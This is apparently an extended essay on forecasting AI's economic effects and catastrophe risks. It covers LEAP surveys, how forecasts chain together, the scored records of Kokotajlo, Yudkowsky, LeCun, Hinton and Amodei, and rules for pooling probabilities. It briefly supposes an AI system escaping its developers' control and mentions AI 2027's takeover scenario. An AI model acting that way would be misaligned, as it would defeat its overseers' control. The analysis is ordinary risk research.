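In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The estimates he collected included 1.5 extra percentage points of annual growth from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from another team. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports a much wider range, from 0.1% to 30% in additional annual growth over the next decade.

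Two of the best-known positions support Cunningham. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add around 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he considers only tasks that AI could realistically take over soon. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which AI also automates research, so that new ideas and new machines speed each other up and growth explodes. As Karger and colleagues acknowledge, these economists largely agree about the mechanisms but apply them to very different AI systems.

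Both conclusions can be right because they concern different people. Cunningham compared authors who had chosen their own assumptions about AI, while the survey gave everyone the same three scenarios. Respondents who expected AI in 2030 to go far beyond the rapid scenario had no closer option. The survey's authors also concede that it had few such respondents.

A conditional forecast also depends on whether the forecaster really accepts the condition. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what would happen if computers could do everything people do. Now that he has, he thinks "things would go bananas". An economist who has never asked herself this may read the description of the rapid scenario and still picture only a better office assistant. Her forecast of 3.5% growth would then apply to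 a milder scenario than the one described.

The written explanations suggest that respondents understood the scenarios in broadly the same way, though it is hard to know how often they departed from the descriptions. When they did, they mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics, which would limit what AI could do in factories and hospitals. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which the researchers think may have kept forecasts close to past growth.

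LEAP repeated a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, in which the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, up from 10% in the original study. The median growth forecast for 2030 stayed at 2.5%. This fits the finding that views on AI progress barely affect economists' forecasts, but only weakly supports it, because ten extra percentage points of probability for a scenario that adds about one point of growth should raise the forecast by only 0.1 points, too little to notice in a survey.

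LEAP also questioned computer scientists. Their median forecast for growth in 2030 under rapid AI progress was 5%, compared with 3% among LEAP's economists. Economists know more about how firms adopt technology and what slows them down. Computer scientists may have a clearer picture of what a system that can do years of research in months could do for a drug company. The survey cannot show which group is closer to the truth, because it measured disagreement, not accuracy. Even if all 69 economists had given the same forecast, they could all have been wrong.

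A forecast for a scenario can be scored only if that scenario happens. On average, the economists gave an 86% chance that rapid progress won't happen, in which case their forecasts for it can't be tested directly. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes the study will eventually show whose predictions deserve more trust, and it can do so for the overall forecasts. But if AI progress turns out to be moderate, we won't learn much from the 2030 scores about who understood the rapid scenario best.

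### Forecasts that depend on what governments do

The survey also covered six policies, and the answers show how much an economic forecast can depend on politics. Without assuming any particular rate of AI progress, economists expect a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to lower labour force participation in 2030 by 2 percentage points, and a federal job guarantee to raise it by 2. This 4-point difference is about the same as the difference between slow and rapid AI progress in 2050. If progress is rapid, they expect the job guarantee to raise participation by only 1 point, which narrows the difference to 3.

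Economics alone isn't enough to predict which policy Congress would choose. Only 14% of the economists surveyed supported a job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, so an economist who assumes that governments will follow economists' advice may misjudge the labour market even if she is right about everything else. The median economist gave a job guarantee or a basic income less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. Some respondents thought rapid AI progress would eventually make a basic income inevitable.

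### Whether AI catastrophe is a geopolitical question

Politics matters even more in forecasts of catastrophe, which some people argue are partly geopolitical. For AI to kill a large share of humanity, it would probably have to overcome governments and armies, or people would have to use it against each other. Someone who trains language models may know how capable they will become, but has no special knowledge of how armies respond to threats, how quickly rival states cooperate in an emergency, or which weapons would work. On this view, superforecasters deserve more weight because many of the questions they have proved themselves on were about geopolitics.

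Forecasters who agree about AI's capabilities can still give very different odds of disaster if they disagree about how well governments would respond. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance that a highly capable AI system will escape its developers' control this century. If one thinks governments would have a 50% chance of containing it and the other thinks 95%, their estimates of the chance of disaster are 10% and 1%. The worried and sceptical groups that the Forecasting Research Institute brought together disagreed in much the same way. They had similar views of AI's capabilities, but the worried group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 250 times higher.

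The opposing argument is that political knowledge helps only while the world works in familiar ways. Political forecasters learn from past wars, crises and treaties, all of which involved human opponents with human limits. If an AI system planned better than any general staff, ran in millions of copies and did a century of weapons research in a decade, past conflicts would be a poor guide to the balance of power. The long-range nuclear forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored are a loose parallel, since a nuclear war would have erased the specialists' advantage in accuracy.

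This argument is strong only for the most extreme scenarios. If AI in 2040 resembles a large staff of skilled hackers and analysts, knowledge of how states handle espionage and sabotage will still be relevant. Even on the way to something far more capable, political decisions come first, such as whether governments restrict dangerous systems and whether rivals share warnings. If AI did become powerful enough to make political experience useless, AI researchers would have no experience of such a conflict either. The argument therefore gives everyone a reason to be less certain, but little reason to favour the AI researchers' numbers.

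### What LEAP's panel expects

In a LEAP survey wave on major risks, run from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the public 35%.

This is surprising given the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at about 2%, and AI experts put it at 12%. The panels and dates differ, but superforecasters evidently don't dismiss every danger from AI. The two groups may mainly disagree about whether a serious accident could grow into a global disaster.

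LEAP's experts forecast the same kind of global catastrophe for different rates of AI progress:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% forecast is conditional on rapid progress, so it shouldn't be quoted on its own. Experts in the February wave put the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress at roughly 25%, 55% and 20%. The institute's summary doesn't include a catastrophe forecast for moderate progress, but it presumably lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress. Weighting the catastrophe forecasts by the chance of each scenario gives an overall chance of catastrophe of about 4–8% by 2100. This is approximate because it combines medians from different questions.

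On more ordinary political questions, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. Both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Both also expected about two of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same number as today. This agreement fits the evidence that specialists have little advantage in forecasting politics, though the two groups could both be wrong.

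The question about restricted releases was nearly resolved within days, when the US government suspended all foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on June 12. The suspension didn't count because the question covered only initial releases and the models were already out. Forecasters who expected governments to regulate the use of AI rather than its release were right in this case.

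Cybercrime will provide a clearer test. Americans reported to the FBI nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses for 2025. For 2031, the median expert forecasts $46 billion after slow AI progress and $70 billion after rapid progress, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid scenario. The rapid scenario's median is therefore $24 billion above the slow scenario's, and its upper quartile is another $23 billion higher. As with economic growth, knowing how fast AI will improve would still leave much uncertainty about the losses.

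Larger political scenarios are harder to test, but forecasters can break them into smaller questions. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes an early attempt by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group. The center wrote three scenarios for the AI industry and the technology dispute between the United States and China, then asked a crowd of forecasters about measurable short-term signs of each.

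### When to multiply the steps

Many forecasts about society take the form of a chain in which several things must happen in turn. The correct rule for three steps is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

No factor can be above 1, so adding a step can never make the outcome more likely. But people often misapply the rule by leaving out the conditions.

Kofi, another invented forecaster, wants to know how likely the United States is to introduce a universal basic income by 2040. He thinks that AI must first be able to do most office work, then unemployment must reach 10%, and then Congress must pass the law. He gives the first step a 40% chance. For unemployment he says 20%, because rates that high are rare, and for the law he says 5%, because such proposals usually fail:

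0.40 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.4%

But the last two figures describe ordinary times. If AI could do most office work, Kofi would actually give high unemployment a 50% chance. If millions of voters had then lost their jobs, he would give the law a 40% chance:

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 8%

His answer is now twenty times higher, although he hasn't changed his mind about anything. It is still too low because it leaves out other ways Congress could pass a basic income. Congress might pass one if AI can do office work but unemployment stays below 10% (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.05 = 1%), or without such AI at all (0.60 × 0.01 = 0.6%). Adding these brings the total to 9.6%.

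Steps can also be linked by something the forecaster doesn't know yet. Suppose three steps each seem to have a 50% chance, which would give 12.5% for all three. If AI turns out to be very capable, however, each step has a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has 10%. With even odds between the two, the chance of all three is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

It is therefore safer to choose the scenarios first, multiply the steps within each one, and add up the results at the end.

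An early step can also make a later one less likely. Some LEAP experts expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything kills 10% of humanity. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a serious AI accident and a 10% chance that a catastrophe follows if governments do nothing. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of catastrophe. If the accident has a 50% chance of leading to rules that cut the later risk to 2%, that chance falls to 0.60 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 3.6%.

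The person who breaks a forecast into steps also chooses how many to list. Ten steps at 80% each give a combined probability of about 11%. If a sceptic splits each step in two and still assigns 80% to every one, the total drops to about 1% for the same event. Each half-step should have had a probability of about 89%. An enthusiast can overestimate the probability by counting several versions of the same route to an outcome as if they were independent. It helps to estimate the whole event directly as well, and to look for the cause if the two estimates are far apart.

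If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Eight independent risks of 12% each would produce almost the same figures, 25% and 6%. But the experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI will strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, and these tools could reach all eight countries at once.

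Suppose there is a 30% chance that such tools weaken democracy everywhere, and that each country's risk is 30% if they do and 4% if they don't. The average risk per country stays at 12% and the chance of losing at least two democracies stays at 25%, but the chance of losing at least three rises to 14%. The experts may have good reasons for saying 5%, such as courts and federal systems that protect some countries better than others, but without such reasons, the cause they name implies a higher probability.

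## Confident predictions by AI researchers and sceptics, and how they turned out

Surveys and tournaments cover groups, but the public mostly hears from individuals. Anyone can make an enthusiast or a sceptic look foolish by picking the right quotation, so each case below has a dated original statement and either a result that people can check or a deadline after which they can. The cases come from enthusiasts, pessimists and sceptics. Requiring a checkable result excludes some famous claims. In March 2022, for example, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", but nobody had agreed what would count as a wall. The sample is still not random, because people mostly remember predictions that turned out strikingly right or wrong.

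### Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), written more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, is an imagined history of AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote it one year at a time, assuming that everything he had written for earlier years had happened. In his story, companies turn language models into chatbots in 2022 and spend hundreds of millions of dollars training them in 2023. By 2025 they care more about letting models work longer before answering than about making them bigger, and in 2026 AI assistants finally do useful paid work. He gave no probabilities and expected real events to diverge from the story quickly.

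A reviewer graded 35 claims about the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The review gives the last two totals as 8 and 6, but a reader noticed that they were added up incorrectly. Only 2 of the 19 claims about 2022 and 2023 were wrong, compared with 5 of the 16 about 2024.

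The reviewer graded the scenario in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so another person could reach different totals. For example, the reviewer listed the claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the scenario's most impressive predictions. But in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) told Kokotajlo that some bigger models had appeared that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

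Kokotajlo also told Collier that he had been basically wrong about propaganda. He had expected political groups to use AI so heavily that the internet would split into separate territories, including a "Christian Coalition" with its own email and payment systems. He also overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories. But he denies that he generally overestimates how quickly AI will spread. His scenario had hundreds of millions of people regularly talking to chatbots in 2026, and he puts the real number in the billions.

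In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his 2021 scenario, then listed several exceptions. Alexander had worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario. There is no comparison group for this success. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that did better, but if a hundred people had written one, readers would now be discussing the best of them, and some of its accuracy would be luck.

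The scenario's accuracy is also weak evidence for Kokotajlo's dates for advanced AI. He later said that his median had been around 2029, and that AI takes over the world in his unfinished chapter on 2027. He thinks many readers who expected another 20 years or more found the published part plausible. If people with such different timelines could all accept the story up to 2026, its accuracy so far does little to show which of them is right.

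In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. His co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. They knew that so much detail made the whole scenario less likely to come true.

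The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that the leading company would be valued at $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. By contrast, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

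The 65% figure depends on several choices. The team averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power; averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had published, which contained an error. The worst score was for how much AI speeds up software research. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, a team member said this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

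In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to roughly 70–90%, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Part of the increase may come from grading a different set of predictions, because the team had dropped some predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been slow.

A modest difference in pace moves the dates by months. The start of 2027 was about 21 months after publication, so dividing 21 by the pace gives the new date for fully automated coding:

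| Pace | Months after April 2025 | Fully automated coding |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21 | January 2027 |
| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 65% | 32 | December 2027 |
| 60% | 35 | March 2028 |

These dates assume a constant pace. With the pace at 65%, the team moved its own date from late 2027 to mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff. The scenario's main claim, superintelligence by the end of 2027, can't be scored yet.

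Some of its political claims can already be checked. In the chapter on mid-2026, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and puts great effort into obtaining chips. The team calls this a miss, though it was about right on China's technical position. It predicted that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones, and they were roughly seven months behind. The team describes its forecast of public interest in AI as its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase.

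### The odds of a gold medal

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, expects AI progress to be more abrupt than the researcher Paul Christiano does. In late 2021 they looked for a way to test this disagreement soon. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave less than 8%.

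Google and OpenAI both announced gold-level results in July 2025. According to the announcement quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI's model worked under the same time limits as human contestants, without tools or internet access. There was some dispute about the terms, which Christiano addressed in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Early in their conversation both men had spoken of the end of 2025, but the final terms required an AI built before the contest. The market eventually resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

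Treating the forecasts as exactly 16% and 8%, Yudkowsky gets a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano 0.85. Both are poor, since neither man expected the medal. Christiano had proposed to measure the difference in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

If AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

If it doesn't: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

One bit means that someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano thought this update could be too large, because each of them had thought about the question for only a few hours and he had never worked in the subject. He had also given a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests. In 2025, the one problem that neither company's model solved was much harder than anything AI had solved before.

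Before the result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that we learned little about progress from the medal, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. These views are compatible, because Christiano was comparing the medal with what he expected in 2021, while Epoch AI was comparing it with what models could do just before the contest.

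### What language models would never do, or do within a year

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models could not learn some things from text, such as the fact that pushing a table also moves the object lying on it. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots trained on text were answering correctly when asked what would happen to the object.

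LeCun chose the example himself and said "never". Taken literally, that is a probability of zero, which gets an infinitely bad log score when the event happens. His defenders can say that the example had become famous, so developers' training data may have included the answer, and that answering questions about tables is different from understanding the physical world well enough to control a robot. Both points may be right, but they don't change how his prediction scores.

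At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he also predicted that within three to five years nobody in their right mind would use the kind of language model in use then as the central part of an AI system. That deadline falls between January 2028 and January 2030, so he may still be right.

Marcus has done better with short deadlines. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models at the level of GPT-4, price wars between their makers, no massive advance and no robust solution to made-up answers. Most of this happened, though "no massive advance" is doubtful, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes his forecast for 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had chosen for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The tasks include writing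 a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a Nobel-level discovery, so the forecast was fairly safe and almost certainly correct.

Some enthusiasts also predicted major advances in 2025 that did not happen. Elon Musk wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" that year, which the same review judges mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin offered a six-figure bet that his company would have AGI, defined as an algorithm that proves theorems as well as he does. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics.

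McLau at least stated a probability, which gives him a moderate Brier score of 0.36. He may also turn out to have been wrong mainly about timing, because in September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems.

A prediction that something won't happen is more likely to be right over one year than over ten. If a breakthrough has a 10% chance each year, a sceptic who says "not this year" will be right 90% of the time, but the chance of a breakthrough within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A sceptic's record of correct one-year predictions is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the next decade.

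### The radiologists

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

An American who started medical school that year would typically have qualified as a radiologist in 2025, after four years of study and five of further training. Hinton's advice therefore depended on how many radiologists hospitals would need from about 2025 on. In 2025, American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, according to Deena Mousa's article "AI isn't replacing radiologists" in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the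 Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton made his prediction.

Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thinks he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. This defends part of his claim. In tests, some programs match or beat radiologists at finding particular diseases, but they often do worse on images from other hospitals. Even a program that read every scan perfectly would do only part of the job, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and supervise them.

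Hinton was well placed to judge whether a neural network could learn to find a tumour. But the number of radiologists that hospitals hire also depends on regulators, insurers and who is liable for a missed cancer. It also depends on demand, since faster and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans. How many radiologists hospitals will need is therefore a hybrid question in Ballantyne's sense, and Hinton answered it as though it were only about image recognition. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would now be waiting longer for their results.

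### Code and jobs

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) judges that the 90% prediction hadn't come true by September 2025. The site is minor, but hardly anyone claims that AI was writing 90% of the world's code by then.

Amodei replied that October that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with, but his original statement was not limited to those companies. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. So even at Anthropic, which makes the tool and has every reason to use it, the share was probably still below 90% eight months after his six-month deadline. But it had been in the low single digits before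 February 2025, so someone who had dismissed Amodei's forecast as hype would have made a larger error about Anthropic than he did.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the work. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of her time writing code and hands 90% of that to AI, which does it instantly. She saves 27% of her time, so she works 1 / 0.73, or about 1.4, times as fast. The AI Futures Project cites an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 in which employees put their coding speed-up at about four times on average. METR's study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of two times.

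In May 2025, Amodei warned of 10–20% unemployment within one to five years. US unemployment stayed well below 10% in the first year, but the forecast period runs until May 2030.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy went much further in September 2025, when he spoke on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* of 99% unemployment within five years, or by September 2030. Like Hinton in 2016, he reasons mainly from what machines will be able to do, but whether that leads to 99% unemployment depends mostly on employers, voters and governments.

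### Near-certain doom and near-certain safety

Yampolskiy is also known for the most extreme published probability of an AI catastrophe. In 2024 *Business Insider* reported that he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 99.999999%. Yudkowsky usually avoids exact figures, but by 2022 he was publicly saying that the chance was virtually 100%. At the other end, lists of such estimates usually give LeCun's as below 0.01%, because he has said AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid.

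These figures don't all describe the same event. Yudkowsky's more recent warnings, including his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply only if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. If governments prevented that, his forecast would remain untested. Yampolskiy and LeCun give overall figures, but neither figure has a date close enough to check.

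These estimates all rest on arguments that could be wrong, and even a small chance of error can greatly change such extreme probabilities. Yampolskiy's estimate gives humanity a one-in-100-million chance of survival. If there is a 1% chance that his argument is flawed, and a 50% chance of survival if it is, the chance of survival is 0.5%, or 500,000 times higher. The same applies to LeCun's estimate. If there is a 10% chance that his reasons for confidence are mistaken, and the risk is 5% if they are, the overall risk is about 0.5%, or 50 times his figure of 0.01%.

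LeCun was wrong about the table and Yudkowsky did slightly better than Christiano on the Olympiad, but these shorter-range results can't settle whether people could control a superintelligent machine, because neither depends on it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, too, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

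In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky's record should affect how much weight people give his estimates of AI risk. Garfinkel was worried that newcomers were becoming nearly certain of doom because a respected figure had expressed that view. He thinks Yudkowsky's record is mixed at best and shows a tendency to hold dramatic views too confidently.

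Two of his six examples are predictions that had clearly failed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement who discover deep insights and write an AI that improves itself without much computing power. He thought it at least plausible that economic output could then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on what we would now call data, and both have been central to AI progress since. Yudkowsky's scenario has no deadline, so it hasn't strictly failed, but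 Garfinkel considers it very unlikely to come true.

The other three can't be scored as forecasts. Garfinkel says that Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps, relied on a theorem about rational choice that later critics found to have little bearing on how AI will behave, and hasn't publicly acknowledged his mixed record. A reader who finds the arguments for AI risk strong will reject the first two criticisms.

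Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better, so the examples are limited evidence of how well Yudkowsky forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who made 60 predictions at 90% confidence would still get about six wrong. To judge Yudkowsky's calibration, a reader would need all his predictions and the confidence he stated for each. That record should include the Olympiad forecast, whose result came three years after Garfinkel's post.

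Another reply is that people should judge Yudkowsky's arguments directly, since a mistake about nanotechnology at the age of 20 doesn't make an argument about AI unsound two decades later. Garfinkel agrees that the arguments are worth reading. He is criticizing deference, where someone who can't assess an argument adopts the number its author attaches to it. Yudkowsky's track record matters for that reader because it is one of the few things she can check.

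Some readers who agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident still wanted to give his general view of AI considerable weight, after correcting for the overconfidence. They pointed out that a person can be an unusually good source of ideas and still attach the wrong probabilities to them. Their approach resembles the earlier advice to keep an overconfident specialist's ranking of events but make her probabilities less extreme. Garfinkel's recommendation is also similar, since he asks only that people defer to Yudkowsky no more than to other intelligent people who have thought about AI for a long time. After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

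The same reasoning applies to sceptics. LeCun's mistake about the table doesn't refute his arguments that people can build AI safely. But it gives someone who can't judge those arguments a reason to be wary of adopting his 0.01% estimate.

### Whether the errors cluster

The reviewer of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the impression that its technical claims were more accurate than its claims about society. A similar pattern appears in gradings of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as still undecided. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade, and its failure weakens the essay's claims about competition between states. A reader commenting on another evaluation,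 *How did Leopold do*, argued that Chinese state support for AI looks modest, and that the government has even held its own companies back by discouraging imports of Nvidia chips. *AI 2027* had also predicted a stronger push from the Chinese government.

This suggests that forecasters who know AI well go wrong mainly on how fast institutions change. Sorting 14 of the misses above by subject and direction gives some idea of how well that holds up:

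| | Expected too much, too soon | Expected too little, or gave low odds |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Musk, Taelin and McLau on 2025; *AI 2027* on SWE-bench | LeCun on the table; Yudkowsky and Christiano on the Olympiad |
| What people and institutions do | Hinton on radiologists; Amodei on code; Kokotajlo on propaganda and on chip factories; *AI 2027* on China | Kokotajlo on the number of chatbot users; *AI 2027* on revenue |

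Five of the seven errors about society were in the direction of too much change, compared with four of the seven about capabilities. If the subject made no difference to the direction, a split at least this uneven would occur half the time:

(21 × 35 + 7 × 35 + 1 × 21) / 2,002 = 0.5

Here 2,002 is the number of ways to choose which nine of the 14 errors were overestimates, and the top line is the number of those in which at least five of the nine concern society. The table therefore provides no real evidence that people who know AI are especially prone to expect society to change too fast. It also can't show that they make more errors about society, because the equal number of errors in each row results from how the cases were chosen.

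A narrower idea fits the second row better. Both underestimates about society concern products that a person or company can buy. The overestimates about radiologists and China involve hospitals, regulators or a government that must agree to a change first. This distinction would be useful for forecasts about jobs and treaties, but it was drawn after the results were known. It also doesn't explain the forecast about AI writing code, since software companies were free to let AI write theirs. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote five of the seven predictions in the row, so the row is largely one person's record.

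## How to combine the forecasts of specialists and generalists

Few people have a long enough forecasting record for a reader to know whose AI forecasts to trust, so it is often better to combine, or pool, several people's probabilities than to pick one person's. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), pooling improved accuracy more than choosing between specialists and superforecasters did. But different pooling methods can give very different results when the probabilities are small.

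### The pooling rules

Suppose five invented forecasters give a proposed AI law a 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60% chance of passing. The simplest rule is to take the median, which is 10%. Two other rules take averages. Let p₁ to pₙ be the probabilities, and let o = p / (1 − p) be the odds for each:

Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Geometric mean of odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result.

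An analyst can then "extremize" the pooled probability P, which means moving it away from 50%:

Extremized P = P^a / (P^a + (1 − P)^a)

This raises the odds to the power a. If a is 1, the forecast stays the same, and larger values push it closer to 0% or 100%.

| Rule | Forecasts as given | Lowest forecast changed from 2% to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Arithmetic mean | 19.4% | 19.0% |
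| Geometric mean of odds | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a = 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.5% |

The median protects against one extreme forecast, but it works badly when forecasters split into two camps. If 11 people say about 1% and 11 say about 20%, the median falls between the two, at a figure nobody gave, and adding one person to either camp would move it to that camp's figure.

With small probabilities, the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest forecast. Here the 60% contributes 12 of the 19 percentage points. The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the five forecasters is right and the reader has no idea which. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five judged the same evidence and were as likely to err upwards as downwards in log-odds. But one careless forecast near zero can outweigh the rest, and a single 0% makes the pooled forecast 0%.

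### Why an average can be too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, found that extremizing pooled forecasts about world events, or moving them closer to 0% or 100%, improved their Brier scores. One reason is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, and two forecasters misjudge it by equal amounts in log-odds, so that one says 99% and the other 81%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 90%, which is too low, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 95%.

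The median shouldn't have this problem, so Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that extremizing improved medians too. They concluded that forecasters keep their probabilities closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. Someone who says 60% may mean that the event looks likely but facts she hasn't seen could change her mind. If other forecasters in the group have seen those facts, the group as a whole has less reason to stay near 50% than any of its members.

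Suppose five people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each correctly says 60%, so the median and both means are 60%. But someone who had all five independent pieces would have odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and should say 88%. Satopää (2014) points out that pooled forecasts can improve when they are allowed to fall outside the range of the individual ones, as 88% does here. He also describes a method that extremizes the average log-odds, which moves the pooled forecast further from 50%. He and colleagues derived it from logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

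In this example the right value of a is 5. If all five people had found the same piece of evidence, 60% would already be correct and a should be 1. Most real groups are somewhere in between, and *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows how the best amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Baron and colleagues expect expert groups to need less extremizing, because their members are missing less of the relevant information.

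### Away from what?

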